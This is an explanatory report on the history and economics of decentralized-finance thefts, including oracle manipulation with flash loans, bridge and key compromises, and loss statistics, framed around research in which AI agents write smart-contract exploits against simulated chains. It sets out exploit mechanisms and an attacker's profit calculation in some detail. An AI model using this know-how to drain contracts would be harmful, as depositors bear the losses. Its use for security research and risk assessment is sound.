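# What the history of decentralized finance exploits suggests about autonomous AI hacking

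## What is decentralized finance, and why does it bear on AI hacking?

Decentralized finance (DeFi) refers to trading, lending and similar services that run as programs on a blockchain, without a bank or broker. These programs hold other people's money. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (Bundi, 2026) counts 1,075 hacks, insider thefts and operating failures between February 2020 and May 2026, which cost depositors $9.45 billion. Most of those losses left a trace on a public ledger. Researchers who study AI hacking have taken an interest in DeFi because few other parts of computer security have a record like this.

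### Contracts, pools and prices

A blockchain is a public database copied identically across many computers, which update it together. New entries arrive in batches called blocks. Each block refers to the one before it, so nobody can change an old entry without changing everything after it and getting the whole network to accept the changes. A user updates the database by signing a transaction, which is a request to send assets or run a program.

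These programs are called smart contracts. *Technical intro to Ethereum*, part of the documentation for the best-known blockchain of this kind, compares a smart contract to a vending machine, which produces a result when someone provides the right inputs and the conditions are met. A contract can hold assets, any user can call it, and it runs as written even where its programmers meant something else. A protocol is a set of contracts that together provide one service, along with the team or voters who manage it.

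Transactions are atomic, meaning that either every operation in them takes effect or none does (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022, *SoK*, a survey of DeFi attacks). Most contracts cannot change after launch, though developers can plan ahead by putting a forwarding contract, or proxy, in front of code they may later replace. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a proxy in only 153 of the 541 exploit cases it studied, so the flaws in the other cases were permanent.

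Exchange pools serve the same purpose as a trading floor. Each pool holds two assets and sets the price by a formula based on how much of each it holds. For example, a pool might hold 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 200,000 digital dollars, and follow a common rule that the product of the two amounts must stay the same. The price starts at $2,000 per ether. If someone pays in another $200,000, the pool must end with 50 ether, so the buyer receives 50 and the quoted price jumps to $8,000 (400,000 divided by 50), even though the price of ether hasn't changed anywhere else.

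This matters because other contracts also need prices, and they get them from a price oracle, which may be an outside data service or a pool like this one. It matters more because flash loans let a person with no capital briefly borrow a very large sum. A flash loan needs no collateral, but if the borrower doesn't repay it within the same transaction, the chain undoes the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender risks almost nothing.

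Bridges move assets between blockchains, usually by locking them on one and issuing claims to them on another. The locked assets accumulate in one place, and anyone who can forge a withdrawal message that the bridge accepts can steal them.

A transaction normally waits in a public queue, the mempool, until a block includes it, and anyone watching can try to get their own transaction processed first. In October 2026, according to the security firm SlowMist, a trading bot on the Avalanche blockchain used this method to take about $7.45 million before an attacker could. The bot's operator then claimed to be a white hat (someone who uses a flaw to protect the owners) and began negotiating a reward for returning the money. Such chances are getting rarer, at least on Ethereum, because users can also send transactions privately to block builders. Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*,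 found that the private share of Ethereum transactions rose from about 32% in November 2024 to 50.1% in February 2025. For exchange trades alone, *No Place to Hide* (2026) puts the publicly visible share at 60% in mid-2023 and below 20% by mid-2026, though its mempool data are unreliable in places.

### One loan, from deposit to withdrawal

Unlike a bank, a lending contract has no information about the borrower to base a loan on, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan. Before lending, it queries an oracle for the collateral's value, as *Automated Market Makers for Decentralized Finance (DeFi)* (2020) describes.

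Suppose a contract lends up to 75% of the collateral's value. A borrower deposits 10 ether. The oracle reports a price of $2,000 per ether, so the contract values her collateral at $20,000 and will lend her up to $15,000. She borrows $10,000 from a pool funded by other depositors, who earn interest in return.

Later she asks for 5 ether back. The contract calculates that the remaining 5 would support a debt of only $7,500, so the transaction fails. She then asks for 3. The remaining 7 support $10,500, so the contract releases the 3 ether within seconds. If she had left all 10 in place and the price had dropped to $1,200, her limit would have fallen to $9,000, below her debt. The code would then have let anyone repay part of the loan and take some of her ether at a discount, which is called liquidation.

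The contract releases assets to anyone who satisfies its checks, even if the checks are flawed, and no person approves or refuses the transaction. Suppose the contract took its ether price from the small pool above, just after the large purchase. Ten ether would then be valued at $80,000 and support a loan of $60,000. A borrower could take the money, abandon collateral actually worth $20,000, and leave the other depositors $40,000 short.

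Undervaluing a token can cause losses too. In February 2026 an oracle at the lending protocol Moonwell priced a token at $1.12 when it was worth about $2,200. Liquidation bots acted within minutes, and Bundi puts the resulting bad debt at $1.78 million. The team had set up the oracle incorrectly, and the protocol's code allowed the liquidations at the wrong price without anyone breaking in.

### How contracts fail

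In *SoK*, Werner, Perez and colleagues (2021) distinguish technical security from economic security. A loan contract can fail technically because its code has a bug, or economically because it runs exactly as designed in a market that someone has manipulated. Most thefts result from a few kinds of failure.

In an access-control failure, the contract does not properly check who is calling it, so a stranger can use a power meant for the owner or another customer. In an arithmetic failure, a calculation rounds the wrong way or produces a number too large for the space set aside for it. Xiao, Killian and colleagues recount how a rounding flaw at the exchange protocol Balancer cost its users over $120 million in November 2025. Price manipulation means distorting the price a contract relies on and then trading or borrowing against it. Reentrancy means calling a contract again before it has finished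 the first call, so that it pays out twice on a balance it has not yet reduced. DL News' *Understanding crypto hacks and exploits* describes the famous case, the 2016 theft of about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO. In a key compromise, a thief steals the secret key that signs for an account, and the contract accepts the thief's instructions because the signature is genuine.

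Huang and colleagues attribute 32% of the 541 cases in CyberChainBench to accounting errors, 23% to price manipulation, 18% to access control, 17% to unchecked inputs and 9% to re-entry. These shares give a rough picture but not much more, because the categories seem less clear-cut than the paper claims. It describes them as mutually exclusive and free of subjective judgment, but its manual review corrected 141 inconsistencies in the labels, some of them on the border between price manipulation and accounting error. It also classifies the 2023 theft from the token SafeMoon under unchecked inputs, although the missing check concerned who was calling the contract.

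That list covers only flaws in contract code, so it leaves out key compromise. Key compromise accounted for 44% of all the value stolen in the records of the data site DefiLlama (2026) as of July 2026. Being able to read contracts perfectly would not have helped an AI system carry out those thefts.

### What an AI agent is, and what "autonomous" means

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. Xiao and colleagues built a typical one for their tests. They gave it a contract's source code, a command line, a file editor, simulated currency and a private copy of the blockchain, and it had 60 minutes to write a program that would increase its currency balance. It could run a draft, read any errors, and try again.

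Autonomous exploitation, as the term is used here, means finding and exploiting a flaw with no human help between the instruction and the result. AI-assisted hacking is a much wider category, which includes a thief who asks a chatbot to explain a suspicious function and then works out the exploit alone. Even careful research can blur the distinction. In CyberChainBench's exploitation task, the agent is given the name of the vulnerable function and the type of flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Xiao and colleagues' agent did have to find the flaw, but in their main test the researchers had picked contracts they knew to be vulnerable. A live theft would also require money for fees, a decision about when to act, and a way to keep the proceeds, none of which are needed in a simulation.

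### Why the record is informative, and where it stops

Zhou and colleagues call the blockchain a "transparent, broad, timestamped" dataset of million-dollar security incidents, the first of its kind open to security researchers. Most of its value comes from four features.

Every deployed program is publicly visible as machine code, and developers often publish the readable source code too. Xiao and colleagues write that all of the code is public, which is too strong for source code. In their own sample of 39,000 recently traded tokens, 23,500 had verified source code, meaning readable code that a blockchain explorer has matched to the deployed program. Among the CyberChainBench cases, 425 of 541 did. For the rest, an attacker or an agent has to work from decompiled machine code.

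Flaws in smart contracts also have a monetary value. Xiao and colleagues point out that the price of a vulnerability in ordinary software depends on speculative modelling of who uses the program and what a repair would cost. A contract has a balance, and an exploit either moves it or does not. Even so, the victim's loss and the thief's gain can differ widely. According to the entry in DefiLlama's *Crypto hacks*, an attacker drained about $550,000 from a pool for the token TENDRIL in November 2026, and one security firm estimated the profit at no more than about $182,000 after costs.

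The ledger also timestamps a contract's launch and the transaction used to rob it, so anyone can measure how long the flaw was exposed before the attack.

Researchers can also copy a blockchain as it stood at a chosen block, with every balance and price in place, and run an attack against the copy. The method is exact enough to check. *TxBench* (Abdelaziz and Ali, 2026) re-ran blocks from two blockchains on a local machine and kept a result only if it matched what the real chain had recorded. But the copy has no other participants, so no rival bot races the attacker and no team pauses the protocol.

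The record's omissions matter just as much for questions about AI. Failed attempts barely appear in it. Of 1,850 transactions cited by two public incident databases, Abdelaziz and Ali found only 5 that had failed on the chain. A failed transaction stays on the ledger, but hardly anyone catalogues it, and an attempt that fails in a private simulation leaves no record. The record also lacks most private reports. When a researcher privately reports a flaw to a protocol and collects a bug bounty (a reward for such reports), the protocol usually fixes the flaw and nobody records it.

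The ledger also doesn't record the attacker's tools. A transaction shows which account sent it and what it did, but a human expert working by hand or an AI agent could have produced the same transaction. The ledger reveals even less about key thefts. Of 166 key-compromise transactions that Abdelaziz and Ali verified, 121 were plain transfers that look like any other payment.

A list of incidents also cannot be used to calculate the risk of an attack, because it leaves out the protocols that nobody exploited and the time they spent exposed. Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) acknowledge this limit in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, which collects 135 incidents from the first half of 2026.

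### Three public datasets

Most research on DeFi thefts draws on at least one of three collections. DeFiHackLabs is a community repository in which each entry is a working script that reproduces a past exploit on a copy of the chain, so it leans heavily towards flaws in code. Most tests of AI agents are built from it. DefiLlama lists reported thefts with date, technique and estimated loss. SlowMist keeps a similar but broader list that includes "rug pulls", where a project's insiders run off with the money.

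| Dataset | What one entry is | Size | Records Bundi drew from it | Records that passed Bundi's DeFi filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFiHackLabs | A script that reproduces an exploit | 690 scripts (2026) | 615 | 163 |
| DefiLlama | A reported theft anywhere in crypto | 1,391 incidents, $27.7 billion (December 6, 2026) | 528 | 379 |
| SlowMist | A reported loss, frauds included | 2,328 events, $39.1 billion (October 28, 2026) | 2,100 | 639 |

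The totals are not interchangeable. In late October 2026, SlowMist's total was $39.1 billion and DefiLlama's was $21.2 billion. By December 6, DefiLlama's had risen by about $6.5 billion, nearly all of it from a single entry for Binance, an exchange run by a conventional company that is not part of DeFi. DefiLlama's separate DeFi total rose by less than $0.1 billion in the same period. Whether a total for "crypto hacks" is useful evidence about smart contracts therefore depends on what it counts.

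Databases can differ even on the basic details of a single incident. SlowMist's entry for TranchePool, dated October 28, and DefiLlama's for Fence Finance, dated October 27, appear to record the same theft. Zhou and colleagues complained in 2022 that none of the three databases they used, including SlowMist's, documented how it gathered its cases, so nobody could test them for bias. Bundi merged seven sources and found more than one source for only half of the 1,075 events.

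Abdelaziz and Ali checked two databases, one from the security firm BlockSec and the other an extension of DeFiHackLabs, against blockchain records. Of the 1,850 transactions cited, only 197 appeared in both databases. For the 2023 theft from the lending protocol Euler Finance, the databases list similar losses of $200 million and $197 million. But BlockSec cites six transactions, which together took $198.1 million, while the other database cites one, which took $8.7 million.

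## How much has been stolen, and by what means?

A few very large thefts account for most of the money stolen, whichever database one uses. Several of the early ones exploited flaws in code. The largest recent ones began when attackers deceived employees, and skill at reading smart contracts would not have been enough to carry them out.

The first famous theft, from The DAO in 2016, exploited a code flaw. The 3.6 million stolen ether were worth only about $60 million at the time, and little of what people now call DeFi existed yet. Zhou and colleagues surveyed the four years from April 2018 and found 181 incidents, with losses of at least $3.24 billion. They sorted the causes by where in the system they lay. Contracts and protocol design failed more often than "auxiliary services" such as key storage and websites.

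### Two bridges in 2022

Two thefts from the last three months of that survey's period had opposite causes, although both victims were bridges.

In February 2022 a thief took about $320 million from Wormhole, which connects Ethereum and Solana. Appointed "guardians" confirm each deposit by signing a message. The Solana contract checked those signatures incorrectly, so the thief was able to pass off a forged approval as real and receive claims on 120,000 ether that nobody had deposited.

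Ronin, a blockchain built for the video game Axie Infinity, lost about twice as much a month later. Its bridge released funds whenever five of nine appointed validators signed. The thieves obtained five keys, four of which belonged to Sky Mavis, the game's developer. Fortune (2023) reports that North Korean operatives had slipped malicious code to Sky Mavis employees. It puts the loss at $625 million and all crypto thefts in 2022 at nearly $4 billion.

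Ronin's contract worked as designed, checking for five signatures and receiving five genuine ones, made with stolen keys. Reading the contract would have shown an attacker how many keys to steal but not how to steal them. Someone who read Wormhole's contract closely enough could exploit it without any keys.

### Balancer, and the rest of 2025

The rounding flaw behind Balancer's $120 million loss in November 2025 was also publicly visible in the code. A contract calculates in whole numbers of very small units, so it has to round. It should round in the pool's favor, but Balancer's code sometimes rounded in the customer's favor. In an ordinary trade, the error was worth far less than a cent. The attacker found conditions that magnified the error and repeated it until the pool's prices were badly wrong.

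Balancer's loss came from a subtle code flaw, but most of the crypto stolen in 2025 was taken by other means. The tracing firm TRM Labs counted over $2.7 billion in thefts that year, according to Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft*, so Balancer accounted for less than 5%. More than half came from one theft of $1.46 billion from Bybit, a centralized exchange. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* attributes that theft to a compromised signing interface, the software staff use to approve transfers. The firm also found that from 2023 to 2025 the biggest losses came increasingly from stolen keys, misled signers and hijacked websites or suppliers, and less from bugs in contracts.

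### Drift and KelpDAO, April 2026

Drift is a derivatives exchange on the Solana blockchain. A committee called the Security Council could use administrative powers over it with two of five signatures. According to the security firm Halborn, attackers tricked members of the council into signing transactions that contained hidden approvals. Weeks before the theft, the attackers had also created a token and traded it with themselves until it appeared to be worth $1. On April 1, 2026, they used the approvals to make Drift accept this token as collateral and then withdrew real assets against it, all within 12 minutes. A few days earlier, the council had removed a delay that would have given it time to notice and cancel the transactions.

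One could reasonably classify the Drift exploit as social engineering, key compromise, a governance attack or price manipulation. Social engineering seems the best label, because the attackers could not use the fake price until they had the signatures.

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by ether. On April 18, attackers took 116,500 rsETH from its bridge. The bridge used a messaging system from the company LayerZero, in which outside verifiers confirm that a message from another blockchain is real. LayerZero's incident report (2026) traces the breach to March 6, when an attacker deceived one of the company's developers and got into its cloud systems. From there the attacker tampered with the servers that supplied blockchain data to LayerZero's verifier, which then confirmed a forged message. KelpDAO's bridge required only one verifier, so it released the tokens.

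LayerZero and KelpDAO were both partly responsible for the theft. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the next day, called it a direct consequence of KelpDAO's choice to use a single verifier. That is true but incomplete, because the verifier that failed was LayerZero's. Until then, LayerZero had been willing to sign for whatever arrangement a customer chose, but it now refuses to be anyone's only required verifier.

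The contract itself had no bug. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) says the whole on-chain system was clean by conventional security standards. An agent that read the bridge's settings could have noticed that the bridge relied on one verifier, but the agent would still have had to break into a company to exploit this.

Sources disagree about how much was stolen from Drift and KelpDAO. InternetUA's *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд* (2026) reproduces the security firm PeckShield's list of the ten largest thefts of 2026, with $292 million for Drift and $285 million for KelpDAO. The two figures appear to be swapped, since LayerZero's incident report gives about $292 million for KelpDAO and Halborn's estimate for Drift is $285 million.

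Drift's own estimate of the theft has also risen. It first reported about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). Its later asset-by-asset list totals $295.7 million, and its recovery plan for users gives $295 million. The best figures are therefore about $296 million for Drift and $292 million for KelpDAO.

### Binance, October 2026

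The largest theft of the year, and probably of all time, was from a centralized exchange rather than a DeFi protocol. On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, which holds customers' coins in its own wallets and keeps its own accounts of who owns what, as a broker does. *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of the money left within about 20 minutes, across 20 blockchains. Binance's first findings were that the breach "may involve a compromised DevOps engineer's laptop", from which the attacker could submit unauthorized withdrawals. The company found no sign of a leaked private key. By the next day it had frozen about $3 billion.

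Binance published a fuller account on November 3, which The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) summarizes. The break-in began in June, when an employee on the wallet team downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. In September, a second engineer interviewed for a job at a fake company and downloaded malicious code afterwards. The attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two wallet developers' systems. The last unauthorized transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance now put the frozen sum at about $2.85 billion.

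Freezing stolen tokens stops them from moving but doesn't return them to their owner. On December 2, The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) described the return of $28 million as the first major recovery. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses.

*World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026) quotes a TRM Labs statement that attributes the Binance theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit. The investigators hired by LayerZero named the same unit for the KelpDAO theft. North Korea rejects the accusation over Binance. Whoever was responsible, the thieves deceived people well before they took anything. The Binance break-in ran for months, and the preparations for each of the two April thefts took several weeks.

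### Ten thefts, 92% of the losses

PeckShield put crypto losses from January through October 2026 at $8.6 billion and attributed 92.3% of that to the ten largest thefts. The Binance theft alone accounted for 73% of the total, and the other nine made up 71% of the rest. The Binance theft was one of 56 major hacks in October, and the other 55 cost about $180 million combined.

Losses in DeFi alone are also concentrated in a few large exploits. DefiLlama logged about 70 DeFi exploits in the second quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter, with losses of $746 million, according to Digital Money Box's *North Korean Hackers Have Stolen $6 Billion in Crypto*. The Drift and KelpDAO exploits account for about $588 million of that total. The others averaged a little over $2 million each.

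This makes yearly percentages unstable. At the end of April, TRM Labs calculated that the Drift and KelpDAO thefts made up 76% of the value stolen so far in 2026 but only 3% of the incidents (The Block, *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses*, 2026). Six months later, the same two thefts were less than 7% of PeckShield's total. A statement like "most losses this year came from social engineering" may depend on two or three events, and one more theft could make it false.

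### Why the totals disagree

The first reason is scope. Bundi's total covers only DeFi, while the main totals from DefiLlama and SlowMist cover all of crypto. Even a total labeled "DeFi" may include losses from outside it. Whale Alert's *DeFi losses hit $1.3 billion in 2026* (2026), from early September, lists flaws in hardware wallets among the causes. A hardware wallet is a device that a person uses to store keys, and it isn't part of any protocol.

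The exchange Binance is also easy to confuse with the blockchains associated with it. The 2022 theft that Matthews describes as a heist on Binance was from a bridge called BSC Token Hub, and Binance's founder told Fortune (2022) that the exchange was not involved. A DeFi total should include that theft but not the one in 2026.

The BSC Token Hub case also shows how much a reported loss depends on whether a tracker counts gross or net. The attacker created tokens worth about $570 million but got away with only about $115 million. The gap can be even wider when a thief returns the money. In 2021, an attacker took about $610 million from the bridge Poly Network and returned almost all of it.

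PeckShield's total for 2026 must be gross, although InternetUA's description of it is ambiguous. The ten listed losses add up to $7.94 billion, or 92.3% of the $8.6 billion total. They reach that sum only if the Binance loss is counted at the full $6.3 billion, without subtracting frozen funds, and the loss from Liquid Network's software flaw is counted at $320 million, even though the thieves returned $285 million.

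The third reason estimates differ is the price used to convert stolen coins into dollars. In the summer of 2026, thieves emptied wallets whose owners used a device called Coldcard. Fortune (2026) reported 1,816 stolen bitcoin and a loss of $116 million, which implies a price of about $64,000 per coin. PeckShield put the loss at $130 million. A price of about $72,000 would explain the difference with the same number of coins. Price changes matter much more over longer periods. At $2,000 per ether, the ether taken from The DAO would be worth $7.2 billion, more than Binance lost.

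### Causes, by number and by value

*11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports the 63 incidents that the security firm CertiK recorded in November 2026, sorted by type. CertiK's figures include a $133 million loss at the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa. The last column of the table corrects for this by subtracting the loss from the wallet category, the only one large enough to contain it.

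| Type of incident | Incidents | Loss | Share of loss | Share without the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 34 | $21.5 million | 8% | 16% |
| Wallet compromises | 11 | $207.6 million | 77% | 55% |
| Private key compromises | 6 | $22.1 million | 8% | 16% |
| Everything else | 12 | $17.0 million | 6% | 13% |

Exploits made up more than half of the incidents but only a small share of the money stolen. The average exploit cost about $632,000, compared with about $7.5 million for the average wallet compromise, even excluding the bank. One month is a small sample, but DefiLlama's long-run figure of 44% for key compromise, which predates the Binance theft, is consistent with this.

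Bridges don't fit neatly into this table because they are targets, not methods of theft. Thieves exploited faulty code at Wormhole, used compromised keys at Ronin, and deceived a developer at KelpDAO. Those three thefts, together with Poly Network, BSC Token Hub and Nomad (another bridge with faulty code, which lost about $190 million in 2022), total roughly $2.6 billion gross, about two thirds of it from code flaws. All of the code cases date from 2021 and 2022, while KelpDAO, the only case from 2026, involved no contract flaw. Six cases can't establish a trend, but they fit TRM Labs' account of thieves moving away from contract bugs.

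The label "code flaw" is also narrower than it sounds. On October 28, 2026 the twelve latest entries in SlowMist's database covered eight days and $18.7 million in losses. SlowMist attributed four of them to a smart contract vulnerability, and those four came to only $2.0 million, or 11%. But three others also turned on rules or permissions that anyone could read on the blockchain:

- In one, an attacker used a flash loan to buy enough votes to take over a project's governing body, and made about $4.85 million.
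- In another, a vote could pass with almost no support, which cost the protocol about $21,900.
- The third was the misconfigured account on Avalanche from which a trading bot took $7.45 million before the original attacker could.

If one counts these as well, the share rises from 11% to 76%.

### What could an agent have stolen by reading code?

Suppose an AI agent could find and exploit every flaw in every contract, but could not deceive anyone, steal a key or break into a company. PeckShield's list puts an upper limit on what it could have stolen in 2026. The agent could not have carried out seven of the listed thefts, which total $7.8 billion. Binance and Bitget were centralized exchanges, Drift and KelpDAO required deception, Coldcard was a device, Liquid Network's flaw was in the software that runs the network, and a "drainer" emptied people's wallets. Even if every other theft up to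 the end of October exploited a contract flaw, which is certainly too generous an assumption, the agent could have taken about 9% of the total.

For DeFi alone, the share stolen through flaws in code is higher but harder to estimate. It was at most 21% in the second quarter of 2026, because Drift and KelpDAO made up the rest. Whale Alert's figure for the first eight months would put it as high as 55% if no other protocol lost money through a stolen key, but according to the accompanying summary, keys and social engineering were more to blame than contract bugs. November's 16% for exploits covers all of crypto apart from the bank. About a fifth of DeFi losses in 2026 seems a reasonable guess. The share was probably much larger in 2021 and 2022, when bridges with faulty code were losing hundreds of millions of dollars at a time.

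Code flaws may well account for most incidents. Their 9% share of PeckShield's total is still about $790 million in ten months, most of it spread over small thefts. Whether those thefts are worth attempting depends on what it costs to find the flaws.

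## What did an exploit cost and earn before AI agents?

For most of DeFi's history, an exploit mainly required the time of someone who understood both code and finance. That person had to read one contract after another, find a flaw, and write a program that turned it into money. Attackers also had smaller expenses and could lose what they had taken in several ways. Together, these factors largely explain why attackers ignored most contracts.

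### The attacker's accounts

For each contract an attacker examines, the calculation looks roughly like this:

expected profit = (p × k × V) − C − F − L

V is the value of the assets within reach, p is the chance that the search leads to a successful theft, and k is the share of the assets that the attacker keeps. C is the cost of searching and of building the exploit, F is fees and the cost of capital, and L is the expected cost of getting caught.

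Suppose an expert's time is worth $1,000 a day, each contract takes five days, and one contract in forty yields a working exploit. Each success then costs $200,000 in labor. If the expert keeps half of what leaves the contract, a successful theft has to drain $400,000 on average to cover that labor, before accounting for fees or the risk of prison. These numbers are illustrative, because the ledger doesn't record how long thieves work, but they would have to be very different for a contract holding $10,000 to be worth five days of an expert's time.

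Attackers may keep well under half of what they steal. Selling a rarely traded token drives down its price, so the thief gets less for it as they sell. The TENDRIL attacker kept at most a third of what left the pool. Companies that issue or hold tokens can also freeze them, as happened to about 45% of the money taken from Binance. An attacker can also do all the work and get nothing, as happened on Avalanche when a trading bot took the money first.

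### How flash loans removed the need for capital

Capital used to be a serious obstacle too. Manipulating a price usually takes a very large trade, so someone who found this kind of weakness but had no money could do little with it. In *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020) studied two February 2020 attacks on the lending and trading protocol bZx that showed this was no longer true. In each, the attacker used borrowed money to distort the price of an asset on a small exchange, and bZx's lenders bore the loss.

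| | February 15 | February 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Flash loan | 10,000 ether | 7,500 ether |
| Transaction fees | $132 | $119 |
| Attacker's profit | 1,194 ether (about $350,000) | 2,381 ether (about $635,000) |
| Lenders' loss | 2,331 ether | about 2,700 ether |
| Best possible profit, calculated later | $829,500 | $1.1 million |

The loan on February 18 was worth about $2.1 million, and the attacker borrowed it from bZx itself. Such loans cost very little. The lender in the first attack charged a tiny fraction of one ether. Aave, one of the first platforms to advertise flash loans, would have charged 0.09%, or less than 7 ether on a loan of 7,500. If an attack of this kind fails, the attacker loses only the fee.

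Qin and colleagues put the return on investment of these attacks at over 500,000%. That is right for the second attack if the fee is the whole investment, but their own figures give about 264,000% for the first. Neither percentage includes the attacker's time, which was by then the main investment.

The first attack also carried risks beyond the transaction fees. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker had only 71 ether in hand. The rest of the profit was tied up in collateral for another loan, and to release it they had to buy 112 bitcoin-backed tokens on the open market. This took two days, and they paid about 7% more than the exchange had quoted before the attack. The difference was about 284 ether, or $75,000, several hundred times the transaction fees, though some of it may have been ordinary price movement. If the price had risen by another quarter, the tokens would have cost more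 than the collateral was worth.

The attacker gained only about half of what the lenders lost. The attack left the exchange's price badly wrong, and Qin and colleagues calculate that anyone could have made about $286,000 by trading against the error.

Both attackers could have earned much more. Qin and colleagues wrote a program that found the most profitable trade sizes in under 13 milliseconds. According to its results, the attackers had earned 42% and 58% of the possible profit. So computers could already do part of the attacker's work in 2020, although a person still had to find the weakness and describe it to the program.

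Aave issued 5,616 flash loans between January and September 2020, mainly for profiting from price differences between exchanges and for liquidations. Thieves adopted them too. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) lists seven more flash-loan attacks between October 2020 and April 2022, involving sums from $24 million to $200 million each. A rich person could have carried out attacks like those on bZx without a loan. Flash loans made such attacks possible for people without that much money, so an attacker's skill came to matter more than their wealth.

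### Why attackers left most flawed contracts alone

Even if capital was no longer an obstacle, thieves did not come close to emptying every flawed contract, at least by the measure in *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities: Vulnerable Does Not Imply Exploited* (Perez and Livshits, 2019).

Perez and Livshits collected the results of six research projects that had built tools to scan contracts for known types of flaw. Together, the projects had scanned 821,219 Ethereum contracts and flagged 23,327 of them for at least one of six types of flaw. Perez and Livshits then replayed more than 20 million transactions involving the flagged contracts and searched each one, instruction by instruction, for signs that somebody had triggered the flaw. They preferred to overcount exploits rather than miss some, so their totals are meant as upper limits.

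They found signs of exploitation in 463 of the flagged contracts, or 1.98%. At most 8,487 ether had been taken, worth $1.7 million at the exchange rate they used. This was 0.27% of the about 3.1 million ether that the flagged contracts had held.

Even that figure overstates theft, because about 5,880 of the 8,487 ether came from a single contract whose own developers had discovered the flaw and attacked it to confirm the danger. That leaves at most about 2,600 ether taken by thieves, or 0.08% of the total.

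Perez and Livshits attribute the low figure mainly to how the ether was distributed. Only about 2,000 of the flagged contracts held any ether, and most of those held less than one. Six contracts held 83% of all the ether that remained in the sample. Perez and Livshits could inspect five of the six, and judged that none of them could be exploited in practice. Four were wallets that several owners controlled jointly, so a thief would have had to be one of the owners. Ether was similarly concentrated across Ethereum, where only 3% of the 15.5 million contracts held any ether and the richest hundred held 92% of it.

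### Does the explanation survive cheap searching?

The tools raised a great many false alarms, which are still errors even if someone can check them cheaply. They also often disagreed about which contracts were flawed. Oyente and Securify both examined 774 contracts that at least one of them flagged for reentrancy, but both flagged only 185.

Careful labeling helps, but a contract labeled vulnerable may still not be exploitable in practice. *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025) tried to write a working exploit for each of 143 contracts from a curated collection of vulnerable code, and succeeded for 91. In 30 of the other 52, only the owner could reach the flaw, or triggering it did no harm.

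However, false alarms probably also protected flawed contracts, because an attacker needed time and skill to tell real flaws from false ones. *V2E* (2026) explains that validating a flaw means showing that someone can trigger it on the actual blockchain and that an attacker would profit. An agent can check both by writing an exploit and running it on a private copy of the chain, so an attacker now needs little time or skill to rule out false alarms.

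The point about small balances weakens more, because they protected these contracts only while checking a contract was expensive. If thieves took at most 2,600 ether from 23,327 flagged contracts, the average was at most about $22 per contract. No expert would check a contract for $22, but the agent that Xiao and colleagues later tested could do so for $1.22. The comparison is rough, because the agent's cost dates from five years after the thefts and an attacker who checked every contract might have found more money than thieves took.

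Some contracts were safe mostly because nobody was watching at the right time. Perez and Livshits found 48 identical contracts whose peak balances totaled 4,867 ether, nearly twice what thieves took from the entire sample. Anyone could have emptied them, but the owner usually moved the money out in less than a minute, so a thief would have needed an automated system already monitoring them. A person was unlikely to invest in such a system around 2017, but the investment required seems much smaller now.

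Cheaper searches for flaws matter least for the richest contracts, if Perez and Livshits are right that these were sound. But we can infer little about modern DeFi from their sample. It included neither The DAO nor the contracts behind the Parity wallet failure, which froze about $280 million in 2017. They counted only ether, although most DeFi protocols also hold other tokens, and the tools they used could recognize only fairly simple patterns. According to *DAppSCAN* (2023), later researchers found that existing tools could handle only about 20% of the exploitable flaws in one collection and about 8% of the attacks in another. The 20% figure appears to come from *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who examined 516 real flaws from 2021 and 2022. A contract holding a lot of money could therefore pass every scan and still have a flaw that a patient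 reader would find, as Balancer did.

Money is still spread unevenly. Of the 23,500 recently traded tokens with verified source code that Xiao and colleagues considered in 2025, only 2,849 had at least $1,000 available to trade against. Xiao and colleagues also compiled SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They compared the revenue from these exploits with several measures of complexity, including the complexity of the code and the time between the contract's launch and the attack. None correlated meaningfully with revenue, which seemed to depend mainly on how much money the contract held at the time of the attack.

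This result needs some caution because the collection includes only flaws that somebody exploited, and there may be very difficult flaws in very rich contracts that nobody has found. Time before an attack is also a doubtful measure of difficulty, since an easy flaw can last for years if nobody looks. But the finding makes sense, because difficulty adds to the cost of an exploit without adding to the reward. When skilled work was expensive, this gave attackers a reason to prefer easy flaws, and that reason weakens as skilled work gets cheaper.

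### The price of reporting a flaw instead

Someone who finds a flaw can also report it and claim a bug bounty. Protocols that offer bounties usually publish the amounts in advance, with larger payments for flaws that could do more damage. For the most serious flaws, the bounty is commonly about 10% of the funds at risk, up to a fixed maximum. In the best-known case, the bridge Wormhole paid $10 million in 2022 to a researcher who had privately reported a flaw. That was only about 3% of the $320 million that a thief had taken from the same bridge earlier that year.

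A 10% bounty is worth less financially than a theft with even a modest chance of success. If a flaw exposed $10 million, an honest finder would earn $1 million. A thief who could keep half of the $10 million would do better on average if the chance of success were above one in five. Fixed maximums on bounties widen the gap for the largest protocols, where a theft would do the most harm. Bounties can still work because most people don't want to steal, and because a reward that can be declared and spent openly is worth more than the same sum in stolen tokens. Bounty hunters can also keep working under their own names.

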